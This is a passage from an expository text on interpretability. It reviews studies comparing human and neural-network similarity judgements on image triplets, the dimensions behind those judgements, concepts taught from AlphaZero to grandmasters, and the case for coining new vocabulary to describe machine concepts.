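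People often disagree about these choices. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that people agreed on 67.22% of triplets from THINGS, a collection of object photographs, and treats that as the highest score to expect from a model. A model can score higher, however. If 70% of people choose one picture and 15% choose each of the others, two random people agree only 53.5% of the time, but a model that always gives the most popular answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time.

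Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, collected people's choices on triplets of pictures drawn from broadly different categories, from within one category, or from both sides of a category boundary. They compared the majority answers with those of a range of image models, before and after adjusting the models to human judgements.

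| Pictures in the triplet | Agreement among people | Original models | Adjusted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Same category | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Across a category boundary | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% |

The original models often matched people well on the boundaries between categories, which is close to what many of them learned in training. They did worst on broad relations, such as a dog and a fish both being animals. One standard classifier scored 36.1% on these relations, barely better than guessing. Two multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better original image models or slightly better, but well below the adjusted models.

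To adjust the models, Muttenthaler and colleagues first fitted a "teacher" model to the THINGS choices. They used it to label triplets of ImageNet images, then trained the other models on those labels. One classifier had placed lizards near plants of similar colour and texture. After adjustment, it placed them closer to other animals. The adjusted models also generalised better, with accuracy improving in 32 of 40 comparisons when they learned new classes from a single labelled image each. However, adjustment changes the model, so an explanation of the adjusted version does not describe the original.

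### Similar choices for different reasons

Two systems can pick the same odd one out for different reasons. To find the properties behind the choices, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, analyzed 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects and 20 million simulated choices from VGG-16, an older image classifier. For each set, they used a program to derive a small number of dimensions that could predict the choices, with every object scored at zero or more on each dimension. This produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

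Two experts rated the dimensions without knowing which came from people. Most of the human dimensions described what an object is or what it is used for, such as being food. More of the network's dimensions described appearance (such as being round, green or stringy) or mixed appearance with meaning. Four other networks showed the same tendency, though it was weaker in CLIP. The experts agreed on 82% of the ratings, so the line between appearance and meaning is partly a matter of judgement.

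Mahner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between the similarities that people and the network assigned to pairs of objects. Single dimensions matched better, with correlations of up to 0.80, but less closely than the dimensions' names suggested. The network's "animal" dimension was also high for cages and mesh, and very low for some pictures of animals. In many triplets, people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions.

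This mismatch matters for explanations because the usual checks had not revealed it. Grad-CAM maps highlighted sensible regions for the network's dimensions, and images generated to score highly on a dimension seemed to fit its label. Both methods show where a dimension is strong, but neither systematically searches for cases where a person would apply the label and the network would not.

*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) examined more than 200,000 dimensions from networks of many designs and found that some recur across networks. These shared dimensions are also the most similar to human brain responses. A concept that appears in only one network may therefore be less suited to a human name than one that many networks share.

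### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A network can also have concepts that people lack. Researchers have looked for them in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had earlier found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the program's activations, although it was trained without any human games.

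Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and human players lack. Their program looks for a concept vector with few non-zero entries that is more strongly present along the line of play AlphaZero prefers than along a weaker one. They keep a concept only if it carries information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if it is teachable, meaning that another AI system that lacks it can learn it from examples and then do better on related positions.

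The researchers tested the concepts on four grandmasters, each of whom worked on three or four. The players first solved puzzles that illustrated these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. These are the results that Schut and colleagues reported, with the number of puzzles worked out from their percentages:

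| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakened the opponent's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move but called AlphaZero's move clever after seeing the solution. The grandmaster got none of this concept's four puzzles right at first and two of four afterwards.

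A grandmaster failed to learn another concept, which involved giving up material to gain space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this concept before the lesson but missed it in a different puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that people prioritize goals such as king safety differently, and that this concept may need more examples.

All four players improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. The final puzzles differed from the first ones and may have been easier. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have shown whether the players learned particular concepts or got used to its style. The study is good evidence that experts can learn something from a machine's activations, but weaker evidence that they learned particular concepts.

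### Existing words or new ones

Schut and colleagues taught their concepts by example, without naming them, but they accept that communicating machine-only concepts may require new language. Been Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, develops this idea with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They treat interpretability as a communication problem. They argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so existing words will often fit a machine's concepts badly and people should coin new ones. A useful new word has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

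They also describe how a developer can give a language model a new word by adding it to the model's vocabulary and training only the word's embedding. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made the answers more varied. These results show that a model can respond to a new word as intended, but not that a person can learn a word for one of the model's own concepts, which is the harder half of the proposal.

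The network's "animal" dimension illustrates the case for new words. Some animals don't score high on it and a cage doesn't score low, so the label misleads readers. Schut and colleagues argue that most interpretability research tries to force machine knowledge into concepts people already have, with limited success.

An advantage of explaining a model in existing words is that people can use them at once. A rejected loan applicant has no reason to learn new terms for a bank model's concepts, and a lender's notice written in those terms would be useless. Researchers can also check an existing word against human labels, as Klotz and colleagues did, while a new word has no independent annotations. The probes that found human concepts in AlphaZero suggest that existing words can describe much of what a system represents, even if it never learned from people.

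Existing words can also be combined. "Animals, cages and mesh" describes the network's dimension better than "animals" does, and Schut and colleagues related their new chess concepts to familiar ones such as space and recapturing a piece. A new word is worth learning when such a description becomes too long to use and people will encounter the concept often, which is more likely for chess professionals or a model's developers than for its customers. Forward simulation could test a particular case by teaching one group the new word, giving another the best description in existing words, and asking both to predict the model's outputs.

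Annotators make mistakes and disagree, so human vocabulary is not a fixed standard. A model's score should therefore be reported alongside how much people agree with each other. On Muttenthaler and colleagues' triplets, a model that scored 60% would nearly match human agreement for broadly different categories, but would be 29 percentage points below it at category boundaries.
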